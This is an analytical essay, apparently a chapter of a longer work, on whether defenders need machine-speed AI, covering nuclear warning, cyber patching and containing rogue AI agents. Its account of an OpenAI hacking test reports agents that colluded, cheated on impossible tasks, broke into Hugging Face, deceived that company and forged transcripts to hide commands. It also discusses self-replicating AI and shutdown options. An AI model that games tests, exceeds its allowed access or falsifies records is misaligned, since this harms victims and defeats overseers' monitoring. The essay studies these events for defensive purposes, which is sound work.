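
A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites have to detect the launch, officers have to assess it and contact the president, and the order has to reach the crews before the warheads arrive. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

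In these few minutes, people have caught serious false alarms. In November 1979, a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed them, but he admitted he had not been sure.

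Unlike in the Patriot losses, the people in both cases had independent evidence or a reason to doubt the faulty system, and enough time to use it. Understanding how the satellites could go wrong would have helped Petrov, and engineers could have worked that out years earlier. A model trained on satellite images might help engineers find such errors today, and they would not need to connect it to the warning system.

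On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia were among the countries that voted against it.

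Governments could still use AI to produce the warning that the president receives. A leader with six minutes to decide and a single alarming forecast to go on would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew, who relied on a symbol.

### Forces that can wait

Leaders can leave the decision to humans partly because they have made it less urgent. A country whose missiles are all in known silos must launch them before the incoming warheads arrive or risk losing them. Submarines at sea are very hard to find. Suppose a country has eight of them on patrol, with 20 missiles each and four warheads on each missile. If an attack destroyed every silo, 640 warheads would remain, and the leader could order retaliation hours or days later. If she waited half an hour, she would learn whether the attack was real, though she would still risk losing the silo missiles.

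Britain has gone furthest in this direction, since all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. In 1998 the government announced that the submarine on patrol would normally need several days' notice to fire. Each prime minister also writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, so the response is set in advance but carried out by people. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same situation. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it would give officers in a bunker the authority to launch. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders less reason to act on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

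Such forces are expensive. The United States expects to spend well over $100 billion on twelve new submarines. It also chooses to keep 400 missiles in silos ready to launch within minutes, which creates some of the remaining time pressure. The submarines have to stay hidden, and if better sensors, perhaps with AI to analyse their signals, could track them, the short deadline would return. The extra time to retaliate also doesn't help protect the people under the warheads, who still have half an hour at most.

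Ships can gain time by similar means. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle detect a sea-skimming missile 400 kilometres away. If the enemy fired from that far off, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would take 22 minutes to cover the distance. Officers could then check what it was and send fighters to intercept it. They would still want the gun on automatic for any missile that the aircraft missed.

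## Cyber defence: patching known flaws and stopping an intrusion

Software companies usually announce a security flaw and release a corrected version, called a patch, at about the same time. The announcement helps customers protect themselves, but attackers also learn of the flaw while many machines still run the old version. Attackers have to work out what the patch corrected, find machines that lack it and break in before the defenders install it. Defenders have to notice the announcement, find every copy of the software in the organisation, check that the new version doesn't break anything else, and install it.

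Defenders can patch a known flaw without understanding it, because the company that wrote the patch already understands it. But once an attacker gets in, defenders may have only minutes to find out what the attacker has reached, and nobody has described the attack to them yet.

### Four days for PaperCut's customers

On Thursday 27 August 2026 PaperCut, whose software manages printers in schools and offices, published a warning about flaws in its products. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through decoy machines on the internet, reconstructed what one attacker did next. The attacker began preparing with AI tools the following Monday afternoon and broke into a first victim, in Australia, three hours and 55 minutes later. On Tuesday morning hundreds of AI agents started the main campaign. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By Wednesday afternoon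 the attacker had broken into at least 440 copies of the software, at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

PaperCut's customers therefore had four or five days, including a weekend. Many organisations need much longer. According to SecurityWeek, the telephone company Verizon found in its annual study of data breaches that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of exploited flaws, down from 38%. The median can include only flaws that were fully patched, so if the other 74% never were, the typical flaw on the list stayed open for longer than 43 days. The study covered the year to October 2025, CyberScoop notes, so it does not show how organisations have coped with the attacks of 2026.

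The number of flaws is part of the problem. The median organisation in Verizon's study had about 50% more critical flaws to patch than a year earlier. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, and describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. *Security Stagflation*, by the Center for Internet Security, describes a similar problem among the people who write the patches, who now receive reports of flaws faster than they can deal with them. Because of the backlog, some have shut down programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, including the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

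Suppose a team can install 20 critical patches a month and used to receive 20. If it now receives 30, the backlog after a year is 120, and a new patch at the end of the queue waits six months. The team could fix the most dangerous flaws first, but it would have to know which ones attackers are likely to use. A model might help predict this, and people could study in advance how it makes those predictions for whole types of software.

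Attackers meanwhile need less and less time. In a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, a freely available AI tool took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). On 17 November Google reported that it had found an attack system, along with data stolen from victims, on a server left open to the internet. The system ran day and night, tracked new patches, and attacked websites that had not installed them, without waiting for anyone's approval, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Google's researchers said they had not seen attackers do this without a human before.

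In an advertisement for its security products, Google concludes that people working at human speed cannot defend against machine-speed attacks. The PaperCut case only partly supports this, because an administrator working at an ordinary human pace could have installed the patch on the Friday.

### How far to trust the Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock is a public dashboard that tracks the time between the publication of a flaw and its first confirmed exploitation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the average fell from one week in 2025 to one day in 2026, and the dashboard's makers expect it to reach one minute in 2027.

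The forecast looks doubtful because a fall from a day to a minute would be 1,440-fold, compared with sevenfold for a fall from a week to a day. The Clock's averages also cover only the small share of published flaws that attackers exploit, so a company that publishes a flaw today should not expect an attack tomorrow.

Recent averages may also be too low because they leave out flaws that attackers will exploit later. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws a day after publication and a tenth after 300 days. The true average is about 31 days, but anyone who calculates it before the tenth attack gets one day. If the Clock groups flaws by year of publication, its figure for 2026 has this weakness, because attackers will not exploit some of that year's flaws until 2027 or later.

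The measured time to exploitation also depends on who was watching. One observer reported attempts to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell 19 minutes after its publication in October 2026, but Amazon said it had detected an attempt four days before publication. Neither report shows that an attempt succeeded.

Still, the direction is hardly in doubt, and for some flaws the deadline is already too short to test a patch before installing it. Organisations can gain time by disconnecting the software. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) took its own website offline because of flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, as it explained in *Our website is temporarily unavailable*. In October, Lahousse reported in *Lek in Citrix NetScaler en de beveiliging als voordeur* that Dutch hospitals and government departments had disconnected Citrix NetScaler, a remote login system. Attackers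 had been using the NetScaler flaw for weeks before anyone announced it, so some of these organisations may have disconnected too late.

The kind of understanding that microscope AI requires causes none of this delay. If a deployed model had sent every PaperCut customer a message on 27 August to install the patch, the message would only have repeated what PaperCut told them that day.

### Twenty-eight hours at DIVD

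The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a group of volunteers who look for flaws in other people's software and warn the owners. On the evening of 21 September 2026, an attacker with an AI agent broke into DIVD's Zammad helpdesk system through two flaws that nobody had announced. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026) summarises the full reconstruction that DIVD and the security company Merlon published in November.

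The agent took over an administrator's session 1.3 seconds after login and soon had full control of the server. Over about 26 hours it wrote 990 small programs, or one every 95 seconds. DIVD thinks a person would have written a few dozen at most. The attacker took the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk messages and nearly 49,000 email addresses. DIVD says the stolen data did not include information about flaws that were still secret.

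DIVD's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, or 19 minutes according to a analysis by the security company Symantec, reported in Infosecurity Magazine. The response began about 19 hours later, and DIVD needed nine more hours to shut the attacker out completely. With either figure, detection took about 1% of the total time.

The 19 hours may have passed because nobody saw the alarm, because someone saw it and thought it was false, or because someone recognised an attack but lacked the authority to shut anything down. Only the second of these would count as a lack of understanding. The published times do not show which happened, but the circumstances suggest that staffing was a large part of it. Most volunteers have a day job in cybersecurity, according to DIVD's *A watchful eye in the digital world*. The alarm went off when they were at home, and for much of the next day they would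 have been working for other employers. DIVD has also written that it has little money and that its temporary funding would end in 2026, so it probably could not have paid people to watch the alarms all night.

A similar alarm went off at Eindhoven University of Technology on a Saturday evening in January 2025. According to Fox-IT, the security company the university called in, an IT employee noticed the alarm, realised it was serious and started the emergency procedure. Half an hour later, the university's outside monitoring service contacted it about the same attack. Working with the service, the university disconnected its network and stopped the intruder before he could encrypt any files, but it had to cancel a week of teaching. The employee's alertness mattered a great deal, but the university also had a procedure to start and people with the authority to disconnect everything at midnight.

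Requiring human approval can delay a response as much as having no one in the office. Darktrace, which sells software that can isolate infected machines automatically, describes a customer who had set the software to ask a person first. The infection came in the early morning, before the staff were online, and the machine stayed connected for hours. Darktrace has an obvious commercial interest in this example, but the delay fits the DIVD case well.

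DIVD's last nine hours probably involved more investigation. The attacker had gained administrator rights in two other programs, which DIVD used to store documents and track projects. The defenders had to find every account and connection that the attacker could still use. Even if they spent all nine hours on understanding the intrusion, that would be about a third of the 28-hour total. A model that gave them the answer at once would have cut the total to 19 hours, while someone who acted on the first alarm would have cut it to about nine.

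DIVD also avoided some of the need to understand by switching off and rebuilding every system in its data centre. This is slower than repairing only the damaged systems, but it works even if nobody knows which ones are damaged, so the explanation could wait until November.

### Whether the defenders needed an AI agent

WATTBA suggests that defenders, too, could use agents to investigate an alarm at night, close a suspicious session, and wake the administrator with a clear report. Such agents would surely have helped DIVD, but so would a program that rang someone's phone, or a rule that disconnected the helpdesk server until morning. A volunteer organisation could easily manage without its helpdesk overnight.

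People cannot study a new program every 95 seconds, but disconnecting the server would have stopped all 990 programs without anyone reading them. Defenders generally have this advantage, because their response stays the same even when an intruder's methods change too fast for anyone to follow.

The response has to come soon enough, though. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker took between five and 144 minutes to gain full control of each of 12 networks. A person on night duty might have responded in time to the slower intrusions. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an AI-run intrusion that took about ten hours, long enough to wake somebody up. The former NSA hacker David Kennedy says that agents stole a company's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, and that the company noticed four and a half hours later. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed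 Time'* notes that nobody has independently verified his account.

Defenders also have to detect an intrusion before they can stop it. DIVD called its intruder "loud and very very messy", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). A quieter agent might have stayed for weeks. Sophos, another security company, argues that AI agents will find stealth hard to learn because little public material describes it and their training does not reward it. It also reports that the same signals catch human and AI intruders. If agents do learn to be quiet, detection will become the slow step. Defenders could study a model of normal network traffic to learn which signs reveal quiet intruders, but only if those signs stay the same for long enough to be worth learning.

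### Patches written by machines

The flaws at DIVD had no patch, and Zammad's makers were still writing one nine days after the break-in. AI systems can write patches much faster.

In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which tested seven teams' systems for finding and patching software flaws without human help. DARPA had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and together the systems found 54 of them and patched 43. On average they needed 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11.

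The competition made the work easier than usual because the organisers supplied programs that the systems could build and run, with automatic checks of whether a patch worked. Google's CodeMender does similar work on software in everyday use. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers had reviewed each one before submitting it. In 2026 Google began to offer CodeMender to customers as part of a larger security product.

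People can often understand a patch written by a model, as they can a short proof, because it is usually only a few lines of code. If each review takes 20 minutes, one person could check DARPA's 43 patches in a little over 14 hours. Checking 10,000 patches would take more than a year and a half of full-time work, and reviewers would be under pressure to approve patches they had not really understood.

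A patch can also be correct and still do harm on a customer's machine. In July 2024 an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then airlines were cancelling flights and hospitals were postponing operations. CrowdStrike had not tried the update on a small group of machines first. If it had sent the update to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

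Staged releases of this kind test a patch using a simple preset rule instead of a person's judgement, such as stopping the release if more than one machine in a thousand crashes. They take hours instead of weeks, but they can miss problems, because a patch may disable something that the customer uses only at the end of the month. A hospital that depends on an old scanner will still want an engineer to test any patch, whether a person or a model wrote it, before it reaches the scanner's computer.

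PaperCut's customers already had a patch, so writing it faster would have made no difference to them. Suppose a company takes ten days to write a patch and its customers take 43 days to install it. If a model cut the writing time to 45 minutes, the total would fall by 19%, from 53 days to about 43. Automatic installation would save far more time, and software for it has existed for decades.

### Removing flaws before anyone finds them

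Many serious flaws in older software come from mistakes in handling memory, such as reading past the end of a list. Programming languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Google has written much of the new code for its Android phones in Rust. Memory mistakes caused 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 and less than 20% by 2025. Nobody has to search for flaws that the language prevents, and attackers who are good at exploiting memory mistakes have fewer of them to exploit.

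Memory-safe languages do not prevent other kinds of flaw. PaperCut's software is written in Java, according to GreyNoise, and Zammad's is mostly in Ruby. Both languages already protect memory, so switching to a memory-safe language would not have stopped either of this year's two attacks.

Formal verification goes further, because it proves that a program does what its specification requires. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years for just under 10,000 lines of code. In a later DARPA project, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and let professional hackers take over its camera software. The hackers could not reach the flight controls from there.

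At that price nobody would verify a whole office network. AI systems may make such proofs far cheaper, as they already have in mathematics, but people would still have to check the specification, because a program proven never to read the wrong part of memory could still let a stranger log in as an administrator.

A model that is good at finding flaws might have learned to recognise types of mistake that programmers have not yet named. If researchers could use microscope AI to extract this knowledge, they could build it into programming languages and automatic checks, and programs written afterwards would benefit. No one seems to have done this yet. Researchers would have to finish the work before attackers had equally good models, but they would not have to do it during an attack.

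### Limiting the damage in advance

Engineers can also build a network so that a break-in does less harm. If 200 machines can all reach one another, an intruder who takes over one can try to take over the other 199. If the network is divided into ten parts of 20, the intruder can try only 19 unless he gets through a barrier. This kind of separation kept DIVD's attacker from getting deeper into its network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, which quotes DIVD.

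The PaperCut campaign also offers some support. The attacker broke into 395 organisations but gained full control of the network at only 12, or 3%. That figure doesn't measure how well defences worked, because the attacker did not follow up every break-in. But GreyNoise saw a protective filter stop the attacker at one target, and found that some of the 12 organisations had not fixed flaws dating from 2021. It concludes that ordinary precautions still work against AI agents.

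Organisations can also decide in advance who may disconnect a machine, and when. Tim Burke, who runs an IT services company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the first hour of an attack should go to containment while the team finds out what happened, and that everyone should know beforehand who has the authority to order containment. An organisation can even give that authority to a program.

Whether it should depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, D the damage that isolation would prevent, and c the cost of isolating a machine for nothing. Isolation is worthwhile on average if

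p × D > (1 − p) × c

Suppose isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs €100 in lost work, and a real intrusion would cost €50,000. A program should isolate the laptop if the chance of a real attack is above 0.2%, so even a poor detector is good enough. For a company's central platform, the costs might be €500,000 and €5 million, and the chance would have to be above 9%. It would make sense to let a program isolate laptops at any hour and have a person on call for the platform.

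Shutting down a system can cause widespread disruption even when the alarm is real. Intersolve, which provides the technology for more than 80% of Dutch gift cards, discovered a break-in on a Wednesday evening in early December and took its whole platform offline. Hart van Nederland's *Cadeaukaarten niet te gebruiken door hack* reports that this blocked the cards of some 800 brands in the week of the Dutch gift-giving holiday, along with shopping cards that the Red Cross gives to poor households. If the platform had been divided into separate parts, Intersolve might have kept some of them running.

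### An attacker who changes method every day

If an attacker uses a new method every day, A in the update-time formula is one day. Verizon's median is then much too slow, and even a two-day emergency procedure is too slow.

| How the defenders update | Update time (U) | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's median for 2025 | 43 days | Always |
| Emergency patching by people | 2 days | Always |
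| Machine-written patch with a staged release | 8 hours | 33% |
| Machine-written patch, installed untested | 45 minutes | 3% |

The update times in the second and third rows are assumptions, and the last row assumes that a system as fast as those in DARPA's final could install its patches everywhere at once. Even then, the defence would be open to attack for 45 minutes a day, and the fastest intrusion in the PaperCut campaign took five minutes. The attacker could also be the first to know about each method, and the defenders' response time is counted only from when they notice it.

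Daily change is realistic, at least for attackers who want to avoid detection. Sophos found one who used a dozen AI agents to test more than 70 techniques against security software within days. But a new technique does not always need a new defence. If separate networks, safer programming languages and strict limits on what each program may do stopped 29 out of 30 of the attacker's methods without any change, only one method a month would get through, making A effectively 30 days. With a two-day update time, the defence would then be out of date 7% of the time instead of always. The figure of 29 out of 30 is invented, and organisations differ enormously, but it shows how preparation can make up for slow human updates, though not if they take 43 days.

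For the remaining 7%, the defenders would have to notice the intruder and isolate the machine. An attacker who changes method daily would try to evade detection too, and people might not be able to write new detection rules every day. The defenders could use a neural network that retrains itself on each day's traffic, but that would be a deployed model. If the network could only isolate laptops, an employee would lose some hours of work when it made a mistake.

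## Stopping AI agents that are out of control

The attackers behind the PaperCut and DIVD break-ins used AI agents as tools. In July 2026, however, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of hacking skill and took nine days to discover that they were responsible.

Hugging Face could at least lock the agents out, and OpenAI could switch them off. An AI that had copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers would be much harder to stop. RAND, an American policy institute, has examined what governments might try.

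### Nine days to find out whose agents they were

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of them. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat on the impossible tasks.

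Accounts differ on why the agents turned to Hugging Face. The company thinks they wanted the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted clues about how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | In an earlier run of the test, agents took control of an internal OpenAI server | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
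| 4–7 July | Their traffic overloaded the server | OpenAI replaced the server and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | New agents reached the internet and started a new message board | |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and hundreds more joined in | |
| 12 July | They gained administrator access to several groups of servers. Most of the agents then stopped running | |
| 13 July | The remaining agents lost their access | Hugging Face locked them out |
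| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert started an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI found the connection, stopped the test and told the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the models most responsible |

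OpenAI found the connection almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI's investigators came across stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already done so because of the break-in.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but that the agents quickly replaced each failed approach with another. Defenders who blocked one approach at a time would have fallen behind.

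### Where the time went

The agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face at about 04:40 UTC on that Saturday, and by about 16:00 they were running their own programs there. They gained administrator access to several groups of servers just under 13 hours later. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the last recovered action came at 14:14 on Monday, almost 58 hours after they first got data out.

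Disconnecting the affected servers on Saturday evening would have prevented much of the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the time of the first alert, but it says the company has since improved its alerting so that serious warnings reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend staffing therefore probably explains part of the delay, as a lack of night staff probably did at DIVD.

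Most of the agents were no longer running by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. A large share of them, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on Sunday. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they do not know which. If those agents had kept running until Monday, Hugging Face might have lost much more.

OpenAI had far more time than Hugging Face. Its staff learned on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, that agents in the test were exchanging messages through an internal server and using it to reach other parts of the network. When the server failed a week later, they found that someone had gained administrator rights. They fixed the flaw they knew about, but OpenAI says its security leaders did not realise how much the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*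 (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

A person had the relevant facts and decided to let the test continue, so a faster defender would not have helped here. OpenAI could have had a rule that any test stops when its agents take over a machine other than their own, and stays stopped until someone can explain what happened. The earlier calculation for isolating a laptop also applies here. If a needless stop wasted $1 million of computing time and a break-in would cost $20 million, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in was above about 5%.

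### What the defenders used AI for

Hugging Face uses language models to pick out real signs of trouble from its daily security alerts. This system raised the first alarm about the break-in by connecting several signals. It is less clear whether people with ordinary tools would have missed it. DIVD's monitoring caught a noisy intruder within 20 minutes, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from what its report calls a cybersecurity monitoring tool. But a company with much more traffic than DIVD also has many more false alarms.

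Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible. At one minute per action, an analyst would need 293 hours to read 17,600 actions. Ten analysts would need almost four working days, and they would still have to combine their findings.

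Whether four days would have been too slow depends on what people needed the analysis for. They could lock the agents out without it. The company retrieved some of the most useful logs only while it was stopping the intrusion, so the full reconstruction must have come later.

The analysis mattered more for the clean-up, because a single stolen credential that the defenders overlooked could have let the agents back in. But defenders can also cancel every credential and, like DIVD, rebuild every machine. A commentator for the security training company SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, prefers rebuilding from clean copies to reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. Hugging Face combined the two approaches by rebuilding the compromised machines, cancelling the credentials it knew about, and starting to replace others as a precaution.

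People alone could therefore probably have contained this break-in soon enough to be useful, but with more disruption. Customers would have waited longer to learn whether the agents had taken their data. An intruder who was still active during the analysis would have been harder to deal with, because the evidence would have grown as the analysts read it.

Hugging Face had not fully prepared to analyze the logs with AI. The company first sent them to commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They now advise other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

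### Relying on agents to explain other agents

The METR and Redwood investigators had much more to read than Hugging Face did. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average were only two million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 144,000 hours to read everything once, or roughly 70 years of full-time work. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and their analysis agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

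Wijk and colleagues say that they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI, but that the agents were clearly less reliable than human researchers. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators could not check it all and had to rely substantially on the agents.

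The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the attacking agents. The rest of the attacking agents had run on an unreleased research model. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to say plainly that an agent had deceived Hugging Face. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

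The evidence was not fully reliable either. Some of the attacking agents had worked out how to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another, and the investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All these cases were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out more sophisticated forgeries, because a successful one would be hard to detect.

The investigators used deployed models to read records instead of studying a model's internals, so none of this was microscope AI. Mistakes in such an analysis can do harm if people act on them, but people can check each claim against the log entry it rests on, as the investigators did where they could. Checking is much slower than reading the summary, so each check reduces the time saved.

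### An AI that nobody can switch off

OpenAI needed nine days to shut everything down, even though it owned the computers its agents ran on, knew which models were involved, and could cut the power. On 20 July its staff blocked the test from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled 311 parts of the server that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July they believed they had shut down the whole family of research models, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down.

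A day before the connection became known, agents based on a different unreleased model had found material that the earlier agents had left on the server. The later agents used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because what they had learned was still on the server.

If an AI copied itself onto computers belonging to thousands of companies in many countries and kept making new copies, no single owner could stop it. The agents in July did not do this, and it is uncertain how well any current model could. A large model needs expensive hardware, which limits where it can run and helps defenders work out where to look.

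A rough calculation shows when people clearing one machine at a time would lose. Let the number of copies, N, double every d hours, and let defenders remove R copies an hour. The number of copies grows by about 0.69 × N/d an hour, so the defenders gain ground only if

R > 0.69 × N/d

If the copies double every 12 hours, defenders who can remove 20 an hour can hold the number steady at about 350. Starting from a single copy, the AI reaches that number in a little over four days. Defenders who start later than that fall further behind every hour unless they work faster or do something that affects many copies at once.

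### RAND's three options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three ways to act on such a scale: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue one. He concludes that none is dependable and that all could do serious damage to everyone else.

A government would cause an electromagnetic pulse by exploding a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere. The pulse can disable electronics and power lines over a very wide area. From a height of 400 kilometres, it reaches everything within line of sight, a circle with a radius of about 2,200 kilometres. In 1962 an American test at that height put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but most stayed on.

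The pulse is feasible in the narrow sense that the weapons exist. But the government would need many explosions to cover the world's computers, and shielded data centres might survive them. The pulses could also cut off electricity to hospitals and water systems for a long time. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first explosion for an attack and respond before anyone could explain.

A government can shut down the internet in its own country if it controls the providers. In 2011 Egypt's government cut off nearly the whole country for about five days. A worldwide shutdown would be much harder, because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and is designed to route around broken links. Wherever a shutdown worked, it would also stop payments, deliveries and much of the telephone system. Copies of the AI already running could continue inside their own data centres,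 although it would be harder for them to spread or coordinate with one another.

Shutting down the internet would also cut off the defenders' own communications. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected its network from the internet for about six hours. Its engineers struggled to fix the mistake because their tools and some of their door passes depended on the same network. Defenders planning a shutdown would need another way to talk to each other and a tested way to switch the internet back on.

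Vermeer's third option includes programs that would spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and "hunter-killer" systems that would find and destroy it. In principle, these could do less harm than the other two options because they could leave healthy computers alone. They are also the most speculative option, since nobody has built a system that could do this. An AI capable enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself get out of control, or the rogue AI might take it over.

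### Which options need a machine's judgement

An electromagnetic pulse and an internet shutdown are both so indiscriminate that nobody has to assess individual computers. People could prepare either one years in advance, so that in an emergency they would only have to decide whether to use it. They would need to know that the AI had spread widely and that milder measures had failed, but not understand how it worked. The delay would come from getting authorisation and, for an internet shutdown, from persuading or ordering thousands of network operators to act together.

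Smaller versions of the same idea are far more attractive. The agents in July used a rented machine at Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack, and Hugging Face asked Modal to lock them out. If governments and the owners of large data centres agreed beforehand who could order a disconnection, they could isolate many machines within hours while leaving most of the internet running. The post-mortem that SANS describes recommends a similar arrangement inside companies, in which each agent has a named human owner and someone is authorised in advance to shut it down.

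Only the specialised AI would need to make judgements at machine speed. It would have to decide on each computer whether a suspicious program was a copy of the rogue AI, while the copies changed their behaviour to avoid detection. People could decide when to release the specialised AI, but they could not check each of its decisions.

Those decisions could do a lot of harm even if the AI were very accurate. Suppose it examined 100 million computers, 50,000 of which held a copy. If it found every copy but wrongly identified one in a thousand healthy computers as infected, it would shut down about 100,000 healthy computers along with the 50,000 infected ones. Some of the healthy ones would be running hospitals or power stations, and their owners would not have agreed to the shutdowns.

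Ordinary software might do part of the job. If defenders captured a copy of the agent, researchers could study it on an isolated computer and look for signs that identify it, such as the way copies find one another. They could then write a detection program that people could read and test before every data centre ran it. After the July break-in, OpenAI kept the research model in encrypted storage but barred its own researchers from using it.

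How long such a program would stay useful depends on how fast the AI could change. If the copies changed their methods every week and defenders needed two days to study a change and send out a new program, detection would be out of date 29% of the time, by the earlier formula. Even if the methods changed daily, a slower human decision to disconnect whole data centres could still work, because the AI can't change its need for hardware and electricity nearly as quickly.

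### Finding out who is responsible

A government would have to identify the threat before choosing any of these responses. RAND has run four exercises with a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants play senior American officials during a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks. Participants struggled to establish who or what was behind the attacks, and their preferred response depended heavily on the answer.

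If a foreign government directs the agents, officials can threaten it or negotiate with it. If the agents have escaped from a company's test, calling that company may be the quickest remedy. Neither approach will work on an AI that nobody controls, but foreign rivals may then be willing to help, because it threatens them too. Officials who guess wrong about who controls the agents could start a conflict with a country that might have helped them.

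In July this uncertainty lasted for a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out. In its 16 July announcement, the company described an autonomous attacker but said it did not know which model was behind it. Better analysis of its own logs might not have identified the model, because OpenAI had part of the evidence. Schneier, a security expert, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agents had run on a Chinese company's model.

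AI could speed up the search for clues, but the two companies made the connection by comparing lists of stolen credentials. Any two people could have done that on the first day if they had known whom to call. If developers, victims and governments had already arranged to share such evidence, that would probably have saved more time than a faster model.

### An emergency that began as a test

Hugging Face concluded from the break-in that defenders now need AI to keep pace with AI attackers. That may be right, but the attackers in this case were capable agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI created the emergency by running them, and Hugging Face then needed capable tools to deal with it. If developers had only studied the internals of such models instead of running them as agents, this break-in would not have happened.

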